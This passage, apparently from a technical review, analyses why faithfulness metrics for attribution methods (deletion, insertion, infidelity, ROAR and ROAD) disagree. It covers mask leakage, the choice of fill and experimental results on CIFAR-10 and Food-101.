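$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Deletion sum}] = d\,f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}.$$

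Putting the largest weight first makes this sum as large as possible, which is the worst result under deletion. In the example, adding noise to $x_2$ first gives expected scores of 6 and 6.5, a sum of 12.5. Starting with $x_1$ gives 5.5 and 6.5, a sum of 12.0, which is better.

The proposition would be correct for added noise with a negative mean. With a mean of zero, every order would have the same expected deletion sum. If the noise replaced the feature rather than being added to it, the best order would sort by $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$, so plain gradients would still have no general advantage. The example with average values still shows that the fill can change which method ranks best, since it doesn't depend on the faulty proposition. Picard and colleagues also found such changes in experiments on image classifiers.

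Infidelity depends on a similar choice, the kind of change made to the input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced the metric, shows that many existing explanation methods minimise it, each for a different kind of change. Whoever designs the test therefore influences which method scores best.

Infidelity can conflict with deletion even on the same linear model with the same zero fill. Suppose the changes are removing $x_1$, which subtracts 3 from it, and removing $x_2$, which subtracts 1. The plain gradient, $(1, 2)$, correctly predicts drops of $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 1 = 2$, so its infidelity is 0. Gradient times input, $(3, 2)$, predicts drops of 9 and 2, for an infidelity of 18, or 0.85 after the best rescaling. The plain gradient therefore scores better on infidelity, while gradient times input scores better on deletion, with a sum of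 2 against 3. The metrics disagree here without any interaction between features, because infidelity treats attributions as effects per unit of change, whereas deletion only tests whether they rank first the feature whose removal lowers the score most.

### Three metrics, three reversals

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are pairwise rank-non-equivalent, meaning any two of them can give opposite rankings. The proof uses a single model with four on/off features. All four are on in the input, and removing a feature turns it off.

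The score is 20 with all features on, and turning off one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. With only two features on, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 6 for 3 and 4, 7 for 2 and 3, and 5 for 1 and 4. Turning a feature on never lowers the score, so the proof does not rely on erratic behaviour. Dividing every score by 20 turns the scores into valid probabilities without changing any ranking.

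The proof compares three attribution vectors. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the selected set consists of the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attributions | Selected features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

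Each metric ranks a different row first. The top row gives the effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is 0 when the test changes one feature at a time. But it is the worst of the three on both other metrics, because feature 1 raises the score mainly in combination with other features. Removing it from the full set lowers the score by 12 points, yet features 1 and 2 alone score only 1.

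Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict only when features interact. If the score were additive, the two metrics would sum to $f(x) - f_\varnothing$ for every selected set, so a set that did better on one would also do better on the other. In this example that sum would be 20, but the actual sums are 33, 28 and 33.

Shanklin and colleagues chose the scores to produce these reversals, so the proof does not show how often the three metrics conflict on trained networks.

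### What does an explanation claim?

Shanklin and colleagues then ask why metrics with the same purpose can differ so much. They describe each metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight metrics in this form and check that each keeps its original ranking of explanations. Seven of them are:

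| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Small squared error in the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features removed | Larger drops for groups with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Large drop | One comparison |
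| AOPC | Top-ranked features removed, in growing sets | Large drop | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features disturbed by noise, in growing sets | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | High score | One comparison |
| Insertion | Only the top-ranked features kept, in growing sets | High score | Mean |

Each choice can change a ranking by itself. If removing a feature raises the model's score, ranking that feature first hurts an explanation under AOPC, which rewards drops, but helps it under the prediction gap, which ignores the direction of the change. Doubling every attribution changes infidelity but not a correlation. ROAR does not fit the scheme because it retrains the model as well as changing the input.

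Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics disagree because people share one idea of faithfulness but fill in its details differently, rather than because people have rival ideas of it or because the metrics are imperfect measurements of a single agreed quantity. Faithfulness means that an explanation is accurate, but one can only check the accuracy of a definite claim, and a list of highlighted words is not a definite claim. The list could mean that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough to produce the prediction, which sufficiency tests. On this view, it is a mistake to look for the one correct metric, and the choice of metric should depend on what the user is supposed to learn from the explanation.

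They try this out on letters that refuse people credit. US lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these with a version of Shapley values. The calculation compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, which serves as the fill. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because the letter should explain why the applicant fell short of approval rather than why they differ from an excellent customer. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a strong applicant.

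It is harder to decide how to handle interactions. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values credit each of the two interacting factors with 2, so a letter giving the applicant the top two reasons for the lender's decision would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would remove the full 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

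Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always solve the problem. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit, as with "awful" and "dreadful". Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions, so their approach narrows the choice of metric but does not always settle it.

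The argument is convincing for deletion and insertion, or comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because "needed" and "enough" are different claims, and a user might care about each separately. It is less convincing for the choice of what replaces removed pixels in an image. A loan applicant can sensibly ask how they compare with someone who was just approved, but few people want to know what a network would predict if parts of a photograph turned grey rather than noisy. Different fills for images seem more like imperfect ways to answer the same question. Shanklin and colleagues accept that, depending on the setting, changing the reference used for removal can either change the question or give another imperfect answer to the same one.

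### Does a shared optimum imply a shared ranking?

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and look for one explanation that is best under ten metrics at once. Four of the metrics correlate attributions with the effects of removing features. One of these is a version of infidelity that uses a correlation instead of the squared error. The other six, including deletion, insertion and AOPC, use only the order of the features.

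The theorem assumes that, for every input and every collection of feature groups, a single map achieves the highest possible correlation between each group's total attribution and the effect of removing that group. Such a map is optimal on the four correlation metrics by definition. The next step in the proof is that a group with a higher total attribution must have at least as large a removal effect. The $k$ top-ranked features have the highest total of any $k$ features, so removing them has the largest effect at every step. Ranking the features by this map is therefore also optimal for deletion, and similar reasoning covers the other five metrics.

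Such a map may not exist, and for the film review it does not. Removing "boring" lowers the score by 0.4 and removing "dreadful" alone does nothing, so "boring" must have the higher attribution. But removing "awful" and "dreadful" lowers the score by 0.6, while removing "awful" and "boring" lowers it by 0.4. Since "awful" is in both pairs, "dreadful" must have a higher attribution than "boring". The two requirements contradict each other because no order of these words is best on both deletion and insertion.

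The theorem in *DeepFaith* states the assumption. The conference slides for a later version of the work, *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), omit it and state that the common optimum has been proved to exist. The film review is a counterexample to that stronger claim.

Some useful models have a common best order for deletion and insertion. Hama and colleagues consider scores that are an increasing function of a sum, such as the probability from a logistic regression. If the features are ranked by their contributions to the sum, then for every $k$, the top $k$ features have the largest total of any $k$ features. Keeping them gives the highest score and removing them gives the lowest, so the same order is best for both metrics.

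Even when two metrics agree on the best order, they can rank the others differently. Let three features contribute $a = 3$, $b = 2$ and $c = 1$ to a sum, and let the score be $(\text{sum}/6)^2$. Deletion and insertion both rank $a, b, c$ first. But deletion ranks $a, c, b$ second, ahead of $b, a, c$ (13/36 against 17/36, where lower is better), while insertion ranks $b, a, c$ second, ahead of $a, c, b$ (65/36 against 61/36, where higher is better). The disagreement is mild here, with a Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.89 over all six orders. It still matters in practice because researchers usually have to choose among imperfect maps, and a proof about the best possible map doesn't show how to rank those.

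The experiments in *DeepFaith* are consistent with this. Guo and colleagues trained a network to produce attributions, partly by imitating existing methods and partly by maximising the correlation in their theorem. They compared it with 14 other methods on images and eight on text and tables. It had or tied for the best average rank on all 12 combinations of model and data set. Those averages ranged from 1.8 to 4.4, whereas a method that ranked first on all ten metrics would average 1, so the metrics still disagreed about which of the available methods was best. This does not refute the theorem, because a trained network only approximates the ideal map.

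## How the shape of the removed pixels can reveal the class

The metrics in these small examples all test a fixed model. ROAR and KAR retrain the model on the altered images, so MoRF and LeRF can disagree for another reason. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that the shape and position of the removed region can reveal the class, which they call class information leakage. A retrained model can then stay accurate even if the remaining pixels are useless.

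In their example, a classifier decides whether an object is in the left or the right half of a picture. Suppose the background is plain white, each picture contains exactly one object, and both classes are equally common. A correct attribution map highlights the half with the object, so MoRF paints that half grey. This removes the object, but a new model trained on these pictures can learn that a grey left half means "left". Its accuracy stays at 100%, and the map gets the worst possible score. With a white fill, every picture would be blank and accuracy would fall to 50%, so the map would correctly get the best possible score.

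LeRF keeps the object and paints the empty half grey. The retrained model again reaches 100%, but high accuracy is a good result under LeRF, so the same correct map looks perfect, though it looked useless under MoRF.

Rong and colleagues describe a map that gets the best possible LeRF score even though it contains no sensible information about which pixels matter. It removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other, so a retrained model can infer the class from where pixels are missing.

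A leak raises the retrained model's accuracy in both removal orders. Higher accuracy counts against an attribution method under MoRF and in its favor under LeRF, so a method whose masks reveal more about the class than another's will tend to rank lower under MoRF and higher under LeRF.

### Information and accuracy

Rong and colleagues use information theory to separate the effect of the mask from that of the pixels. The entropy of the class $C$ measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

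$$H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c).$$

Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and ten have $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. Let $x'$ be the image after removal and filling. The conditional entropy $H(C\mid x')$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we have seen $x'$, and the mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

$$I(x';C) = H(C) - H(C\mid x').$$

ROAR measures accuracy rather than information, but the two are related. For two equally common classes, the accuracy of the best possible classifier satisfies

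$$\frac{1 + I(x';C)}{2} \;\le\; \text{Acc} \;\le\; H_2^{-1}\big(1 - I(x';C)\big),$$

where $H_2(a)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $a$, and the inverse takes the value between ½ and 1. With no information, both bounds are 50%. With 1 bit, both are 100%. With half a bit, the accuracy can be anywhere from 75% to 89%.

The bounds arise because the same average information can be spread differently across images. An image supplies $1 - H_2(a)$ bits if the best guess of its class is right with probability $a$. If the best guess is 89% likely to be right for every image, each supplies half a bit. If instead half the images reveal the class with certainty and the other half reveal nothing about it, the average is also half a bit, but the accuracy is only 75%. Because $1 - H_2(a)$ curves upwards, these are the highest and lowest accuracies possible for an average of half a bit.

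More information therefore usually means higher accuracy, but not always. One set of images could supply 0.5 bits and allow 89% accuracy, while another supplies 0.6 bits and allows only 80%.

### Separating the mask from the pixels

Let $M$ be the mask. By the chain rule of information theory, we can count the information in $x'$ and $M$ together by starting with either one and adding whatever the other contributes:

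$$I(C;x',M) = I(C;M) + I(C;x'\mid M) = I(C;x') + I(C;M\mid x').$$

Rearranging gives the identity at the centre of the analysis by Rong and colleagues:

$$\underbrace{I(C;x')}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

- The evaluation outcome is the information available to the retrained model.
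- Feature information is what the filled image adds for someone who already knows the mask. Rong and colleagues regard this as the quantity that the test should measure.
- Mask information is what the mask reveals about the class by itself.
- The mitigator is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image. If the fill hides the mask well, the mitigator can cancel the mask information.

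For the left-or-right pictures, the values in bits are:

| Removal order and fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, grey fill | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| MoRF, white fill | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| LeRF, grey fill | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| LeRF, white fill | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness of the identity. The empty half of the picture is already white, so painting it white changes nothing, and the retrained model still sees the object. Yet the identity assigns the whole bit to the mask and none to the features, because the pixels add no information about the class once you know the mask. Rong and colleagues define leakage as mask information that exceeds the mitigator, and by that definition even this unchanged picture leaks. An excess therefore does not prove that a model inferred the class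 from which pixels were removed, because the visible pixels may also reveal the class.

### Fills that expose the mask and fills that hide it

If the fill is a value that never occurs in real images, we can recover the mask by finding the pixels with that value. Rong and colleagues call such a fill invertible. Because $x'$ then determines $M$, $M$ adds no further information about the class, and the mitigator is zero. The outcome is then the sum of the feature information and the mask information. The best retrained model will be at least as accurate as the best model that sees only the mask, however uninformative the remaining pixels are.

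The opposite is a minimally revealing fill. The chain rule also gives

$$I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x') = I(x';M) - I(x';M\mid C).$$

The left-hand side, the leak, vanishes if the filled image and the mask are independent within each class, which makes the last term zero, and if the filled image also contains almost no information about the mask overall. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition cannot hold exactly in general. If the mask and the remaining pixels both depend on the class, they are related through it, as in the last row of the table.

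*Hide&Seek* (2026) proposes drawing the missing values from their true distribution given the remaining features. The filled images then have the same distribution as real ones, so a model cannot distinguish them from real images. But the proof assumes that the set of remaining features is fixed. An attribution method chooses a different set for each image, and this choice can itself distort the distribution.

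A realistic fill such as inpainting can also restore what was removed. In the left-or-right example, an empty left half means the object must be on the right, so a perfect fill would paint it back there. Accuracy would return to 100%, even though the hole would no longer be visible.

Another approach is to reduce the information in the mask itself, which is a goal of *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024). A removal pattern that does not depend on the image would eliminate that information.

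### How much the masks reveal on CIFAR-10

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that labelled 84.5% of the test images correctly. They used eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each alone or combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-squared or VarGrad. They turned the attribution maps into black-and-white masks and trained new ResNet-18 networks to predict the class from the masks alone.

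For Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the accuracy reached almost 80%. The two-class bounds do not apply to ten classes, but Fano's inequality shows that 80% accuracy requires at least about 2 of the 3.3 bits.

They also tested whether a small network with three convolutional layers could tell which pixels of an image were original and which were filled. When the fill was the mean colour of the data set, the network's error rate was close to zero. The mask can therefore be recovered almost exactly from the filled image, so the mitigator should be negligible.

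The next table gives the accuracy for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad and the mean fill, for retrained networks and for the original network.

| Pixels removed | MoRF, retrained | MoRF, original network | LeRF, retrained | LeRF, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9% | 44.1% | 80.9% | 74.3% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 14.7% | 81.3% | 57.6% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 46.7% |

With the top-ranked 90% of the pixels removed, the original network was barely better than chance, but a retrained one still classified 65.2% of the images correctly. Of the four methods based on Integrated Gradients, this method ranked last under MoRF and first under LeRF with retraining, as expected if its masks leaked the most information about the class.

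Some of the retrained networks' accuracy may come from the remaining pixels rather than the mask. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes one way this can happen under MoRF, which removes pixels with negative attributions last. These pixels may support "cat" but count against it because they support "dog" even more strongly. Once the main evidence for "cat" is gone, a new model can use them to recognise cats. But when Rong and colleagues replaced the mean colour with a fill that is harder to detect, the retrained accuracy under MoRF at 50% removal fell from 75.0% to 67.5%. The visible holes probably accounted for at least that 7.5-point difference.

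Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of information. With the mean fill, the retrained networks never exceeded 75.6% accuracy under MoRF, although they could in principle have ignored the pixel values and matched the mask-only classifier's accuracy of almost 80%.

### Explainers that learn to signal the answer

The idea that the choice of features can reveal the label is older than the work on ROAR masks. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found this effect in explainers that train two networks together. The first network selects a few features, which are supposed to be the explanation, and the second predicts the label from those features alone.

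One such explainer, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The network that selects the pixel can recognise the digit itself and choose a different position for each digit. The network that classifies the digit then only has to learn which position stands for which digit. Jethani and colleagues proved that explainers of this kind that penalise larger selections will select at most one feature at their optimum, provided that the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes.

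EVAL-X detects such codes by scoring selections with a separate predictor trained on random masks. Random masks have no connection to the class, so the predictor has no code to learn. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4% on the digits, close to chance, and from 75.0% to 54.0% on recognising an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The digit score may be slightly too low, because the random masks kept about half the pixels and an almost empty image was unlike those the predictor was trained on. But the brightness of one pixel could not distinguish ten digits 96% of the time.

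Jethani and colleagues also warned that a model retrained under ROAR can learn these codes. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) later proved that ROAR can give its best score to an explanation that encodes the label. By their definition, an explanation encodes the label if knowing which features it selected helps to predict the label beyond what the values of those features reveal.

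In their image experiment, each image contains a coloured patch and two animal photographs, and the colour determines which photograph sets the label, "cat" or "dog". One explanation selects the photograph that sets the label but leaves out the colour. Removing that photograph destroys all information about the label, so ROAR scored this explanation as highly as the correct one, which includes the colour. The mask therefore gives an incomplete explanation a good score under MoRF, the opposite of its effect in the left-or-right example, where a correct map scored badly.

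Methods that explain a particular class can also reveal the true label through the features they select, if the evaluator gives them that label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) found that a predictor given only the features selected by such methods could do better than one given all the features. Errors in the predictor were too small to explain the whole gain, which suggests that the selection leaked the label.

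### Fixed models and faithful maps

The information argument holds exactly only for a model that makes the best possible use of the altered images, which retraining approximates. A fixed model was not trained on those images, so it has not learned how the masks relate to the classes. The upper bound on accuracy still applies to it, because no classifier can beat the best one, but the lower bound does not. Tomsett and colleagues found the reversal between MoRF and LeRF in a fixed network, so a link between masks and classes learned during retraining cannot explain it.

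*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) nevertheless cites leakage as a concern for insertion and deletion, which do not retrain the model. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) provide some support for this in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and covered objects in its input images exactly along their outlines. For comparison, they cut each mask into quarters and swapped those in opposite corners, which destroys the shape but covers the same area. They tested both kinds of mask with grey fill, black fill and their own method, which keeps the covered region out of the network's computations at every layer.

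If a network recognises an object by the shape of the hole, it should lose less accuracy when the mask follows the object's outline. This happened for sunglasses and obelisks with grey and black fills, compared with the method that hides the region. For T-shirts, accuracy could be higher with the whole shirt covered than with the broken mask, which can leave parts of the shirt visible. Colour may explain some of this, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. A fixed network can therefore be influenced by a mask without learning a code, because the hole may look like the object.

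A good attribution can also produce a mask that reveals the class. If a network recognises horses by their outline, its attribution maps should trace horses, and anyone could name the animal from the resulting mask. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) prove that for a selection to be free of leakage, the probability of choosing a set of features must depend only on the values of those features. Attribution methods generally compute their scores from the whole image, so few of them could satisfy this condition.

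The mask-only accuracy of almost 80% therefore has at least two possible explanations. The masks may trace the objects, or they may encode the network's prediction less visibly, as L2X's single pixels do. Training the same classifier on masks from an edge detector would help distinguish these explanations, because those masks cannot encode the network's prediction.

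## Does hiding the removed pixels make the rankings agree?

If retrained networks can predict the class from the shape of the holes, a fill that hides the holes should bring the MoRF and LeRF rankings closer together. Rong and colleagues designed such a fill and tested it on retrained networks and, in a test called ROAD, on the original network without retraining.

### How the ROAD fill works

Rong and colleagues wanted a fill that is hard to detect, fast enough to run on every image in a data set, and has few settings to choose. They relied on the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. The fill therefore sets each removed pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

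$$x_{\text{removed}} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{n \in A} x_n + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{n \in B} x_n.$$

Here $A$ is the set of four pixels that share a side with the removed one, and $B$ is the set of four diagonal neighbours. The weights add up to 1, and each pixel in $A$ counts twice as much as each pixel in $B$.

If all eight neighbours are intact, the formula gives the value directly. If some are missing too, the equations for all the removed pixels have to be solved together. Each equation involves at most nine pixels, so the system is sparse and quick to solve even when much of the image is gone. Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise that every filled pixel is an exact weighted mean of its neighbours.

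For example, suppose a vertical edge separates a dark area with brightness 0.2 from a light area with brightness 0.8, and we remove two pixels that face each other across the edge. Call the dark one $p$ and the light one $q$. Then

$$p = \frac{3(0.2) + q}{6} + \frac{2(0.2) + 2(0.8)}{12}, \qquad q = \frac{3(0.8) + p}{6} + \frac{2(0.8) + 2(0.2)}{12}.$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.37$ and $q \approx 0.63$. A constant fill of 0.5 would remove the edge there, while the linear fill leaves a softer edge. The linear fill hides the hole better, but it also restores part of what we removed.

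Rong and colleagues tested how well the linear fill hides the mask by training a small network to find the filled pixels. The same kind of network had found mean-coloured pixels almost without error, but it made far more mistakes with the linear fill.

### Agreement on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used the same ResNet-18 and the same eight attribution methods as the test of what masks reveal. For the four methods based on Integrated Gradients, retrained networks gave these rankings, from best to worst:

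| Rank | Constant fill, MoRF | Constant fill, LeRF | Linear fill, MoRF and LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients alone | With SmoothGrad | With SmoothGrad |
| 2 | With VarGrad | Integrated Gradients alone | Integrated Gradients alone |
| 3 | With SmoothGrad-squared | With SmoothGrad-squared | With SmoothGrad-squared |
| 4 | With SmoothGrad | With VarGrad | With VarGrad |

With the constant fill, the ranks differ by 1, 2, 0 and 3 places. The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 84/60 = -0.4$. With the linear fill, the two orders match and $\rho$ is 1.

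The LeRF ranking is the same with both fills, but under MoRF, SmoothGrad moved from last place to first. This fits the leakage explanation well, since SmoothGrad's masks were the ones that revealed so much about the class.

Rong and colleagues ranked all eight methods at each percentage of removed pixels, then computed the correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings. Switching from the constant fill to the linear one raised the correlation from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining, and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it.

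These figures varied by only about 0.01 over five repeated runs, but that is weak evidence of how they would change with other attribution methods. The $\rho$ between two random orders of eight methods has a standard deviation of about 0.38. The eight methods here are also closely related, since they are four versions each of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

The linear fill also made retraining matter much less. With the constant fill, the rankings from retrained networks and from the original network had correlations of only 0.15 under MoRF and 0.09 under LeRF. With the linear fill, these rose to 0.84 and 0.94. Rong and colleagues concluded that an evaluator can skip retraining. Evaluating Integrated Gradients took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD. The time saved comes entirely from not retraining, because the linear fill is slower than the constant fill,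 which took 18 seconds on the original network.

### A generative fill and a second data set

In their appendices, Rong and colleagues report two further tests that later papers rarely mention. One tried a third fill, a generative network trained to complete images with missing pixels. Its results look more natural than those of the linear fill, and its pixels were the hardest for the small detection network to identify.

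The other test repeated the whole comparison on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of 101 kinds of dishes, with a ResNet-50 that classified 81.7% of the test images correctly. The next table gives the correlation between MoRF and LeRF in each case when both orders use the same fill.

| Data set | Network | Constant fill | Linear fill | Generative fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
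| CIFAR-10 | Original | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101 | Retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101 | Original | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

The fills get harder to detect from left to right, but agreement rises throughout only in the third row, so hiding the mask is not enough to make the rankings agree. On CIFAR-10, agreement rises and then falls. On Food-101 with the original network, it falls at each step. The linear fill in that last row is ROAD as Rong and colleagues recommend it, and its rankings agree less well across the two orders than those from the constant fill it was meant to replace.

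The case for skipping retraining is stronger. On Food-101, the linear fill raised the correlation between retrained and original networks from 0.12 to 0.81 under MoRF, and from 0.02 to 0.81 under LeRF. The main text's claim that Food-101 supports the CIFAR-10 findings is therefore right about skipping retraining, but only half right about the removal orders.

In response to the Food-101 result, Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' accuracy curves often lie very close together on this data set, so small differences can change the ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method might be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels and deserve a better rank under LeRF than under MoRF.

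The Food-101 rankings are probably less reliable because the curves are close together, but noise should pull correlations towards zero, and −0.44 is some way below zero. Repeating the evaluation changed the three correlations for the original network by at most about 0.01, though a different set of photographs or a newly trained ResNet-50 might change them more.

The other reply is reasonable, since MoRF and LeRF test different claims when features interact. But it also weakens the case for ROAD. If two unbiased tests can disagree, more agreement does not by itself mean less bias. For example, ranking attribution methods alphabetically would give the same result for MoRF and LeRF without measuring faithfulness.

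### Did hiding the mask cause the agreement?

Rong and colleagues put their conclusion cautiously, writing that the rise on CIFAR-10 "might imply" that leakage causes a major share of the inconsistency. The difficulty is that switching from a constant fill to a linear one changes at least three things:

- The mask becomes harder to recover, which reduces leakage.
- The altered images look more like ordinary photographs, which reduces the distribution shift.
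- The fill restores some of the removed information, as in the example of the edge.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly object, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, that ROAD replaces pixels with meaningful values instead of fully removing them.

Leakage is a poor explanation for the original network's results, because that network never learned which masks go with which classes. Its MoRF–LeRF correlation on CIFAR-10 still rose by 0.57, almost as much as the 0.62 for retrained networks. Something other than a learned link between masks and classes must account for most of the original network's rise, and it may have contributed to the rise with retraining too.

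Distribution shift is an obvious candidate explanation. After LeRF removed half the pixels, as ranked by Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the original network classified 57.6% of the images correctly with the constant fill and 81.0% with the linear one, close to its 84.5% on intact images. Both sets of images had lost the same pixels, so the constant fill evidently disturbed the network in a way that had little to do with those pixels' importance. Rong and colleagues also credit the smaller distribution shift for the closer match between retrained and original networks.

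Restored information also seems to matter. After MoRF removed 10% of the pixels according to the same attribution method, retrained networks were 74.9% accurate with the constant fill, 69.7% with the linear fill and 74.8% with the generative one. If leakage alone determined accuracy, the generative fill should have given the lowest figure, because it hides the mask best. Perhaps it restored some of the missing information. Its errors may also explain part of its poor agreement. In one example it gave a dog new markings, and it produced visible artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing.

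### Using different fills for the two orders

The appendices also contain correlations between rankings made with different fills, which Rong and colleagues do not discuss. For the original network on CIFAR-10, they are:

| Fill under MoRF | LeRF, constant fill | LeRF, linear fill | LeRF, generative fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Generative | 0.77 | 0.22 | −0.07 |

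The best agreement, 0.81, is between MoRF with the constant fill and LeRF with the linear fill. Hiding the mask in both orders gives only 0.58, but it should work better than hiding it in one if the rankings agreed because the mask was hidden. The pattern is similar on Food-101, where LeRF with the constant fill has a correlation of 0.85 with MoRF under the linear fill and 0.89 with MoRF under the generative fill. Using the same fill for both orders gives −0.03 for linear and −0.44 for generative. The correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 also make it unlikely that the Food-101 rankings are mostly noise.

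A possible explanation is that some attribution maps scatter their highest- and lowest-ranked pixels across the image while others group them into compact regions. With a constant fill, scattered holes create artificial edges everywhere, so they should disturb the network more than one large hole of the same total area. With a fill that uses the surroundings, the large hole should disturb the network more, because its middle is harder to reconstruct than isolated pixels.

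Scattered maps would then do well under MoRF with a constant fill, where a large drop is good, and under LeRF with a linear fill, where a small drop is good. Compact maps would do well under MoRF with a linear fill and LeRF with a constant fill. Rankings from the two orders would agree when the fills differ and conflict when they are the same, which roughly matches the table. The exception is the 0.58 for the linear fill in both orders, so scatter can explain only part of the pattern.

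An experiment with randomly chosen patches supports the assumption about scatter. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) removed random patches from ImageNet photographs and measured how much confidence a ResNet-50 kept in its original prediction. When the same share of the image was removed, the network kept more confidence with few large patches if the fill was simple, such as the mean colour, but with many small patches if the fill was inpainted. Because the patches were random, the difference cannot come from masks that reveal the class. ROAD is also sensitive to the shape of the mask in another way. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that blurring an attribution map usually improves its ROAD score.

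Leakage is a more plausible explanation for the results with retraining. Retrained networks have seen the fill during training, so the distribution shift should matter much less. On CIFAR-10, changing only the MoRF fill from constant to linear raised the correlation from −0.01 to 0.48, whereas changing only the LeRF fill raised it to 0.16. On Food-101, changing the MoRF fill raised it from −0.26 to 0.41, and changing the LeRF fill lowered it to −0.40. Hiding the mask should matter more under MoRF, because the most useful pixels are gone and a network has more to gain from the mask's shape. But restored information could also produce this pattern, because it too should help more when the most useful pixels are gone.

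To separate leakage from the other effects of the fill, one could keep the linear fill and give the retrained network the mask as an additional input. This would bring back the leak without changing the filled image. If the MoRF–LeRF correlation on CIFAR-10 then fell from 0.61 to around zero, leakage would be the main cause of the conflict under retraining. If it stayed near 0.61, the other effects of the fill would be a better explanation.

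### How later papers use ROAD

Some later papers treat the agreement between the two orders as more settled than it is. *H-Sets* (2026) runs ROAD only in the MoRF order, stating that the original paper found the same results for both. But the original figures for agreement between the orders under ROAD are 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on Food-101, so a method's rank under MoRF is only a limited guide to its rank under LeRF. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) likewise describes the fill as effectively removing the information about the mask, while Rong and colleagues claimed only to reduce it. *GOAR* also points out that the fill depends on properties of images and so cannot be used for other kinds of data. In a table of loan applications, for instance, there is no reason to expect an applicant's income to be close to the average of the neighbouring columns.

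Another practice is to combine the two orders. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM), defines a method's ROAD score as the model's confidence under LeRF minus its confidence under MoRF, averaged over several percentages of removed pixels. This version of the SRG gives a single ranking, which doesn't show whether the two orders agreed.

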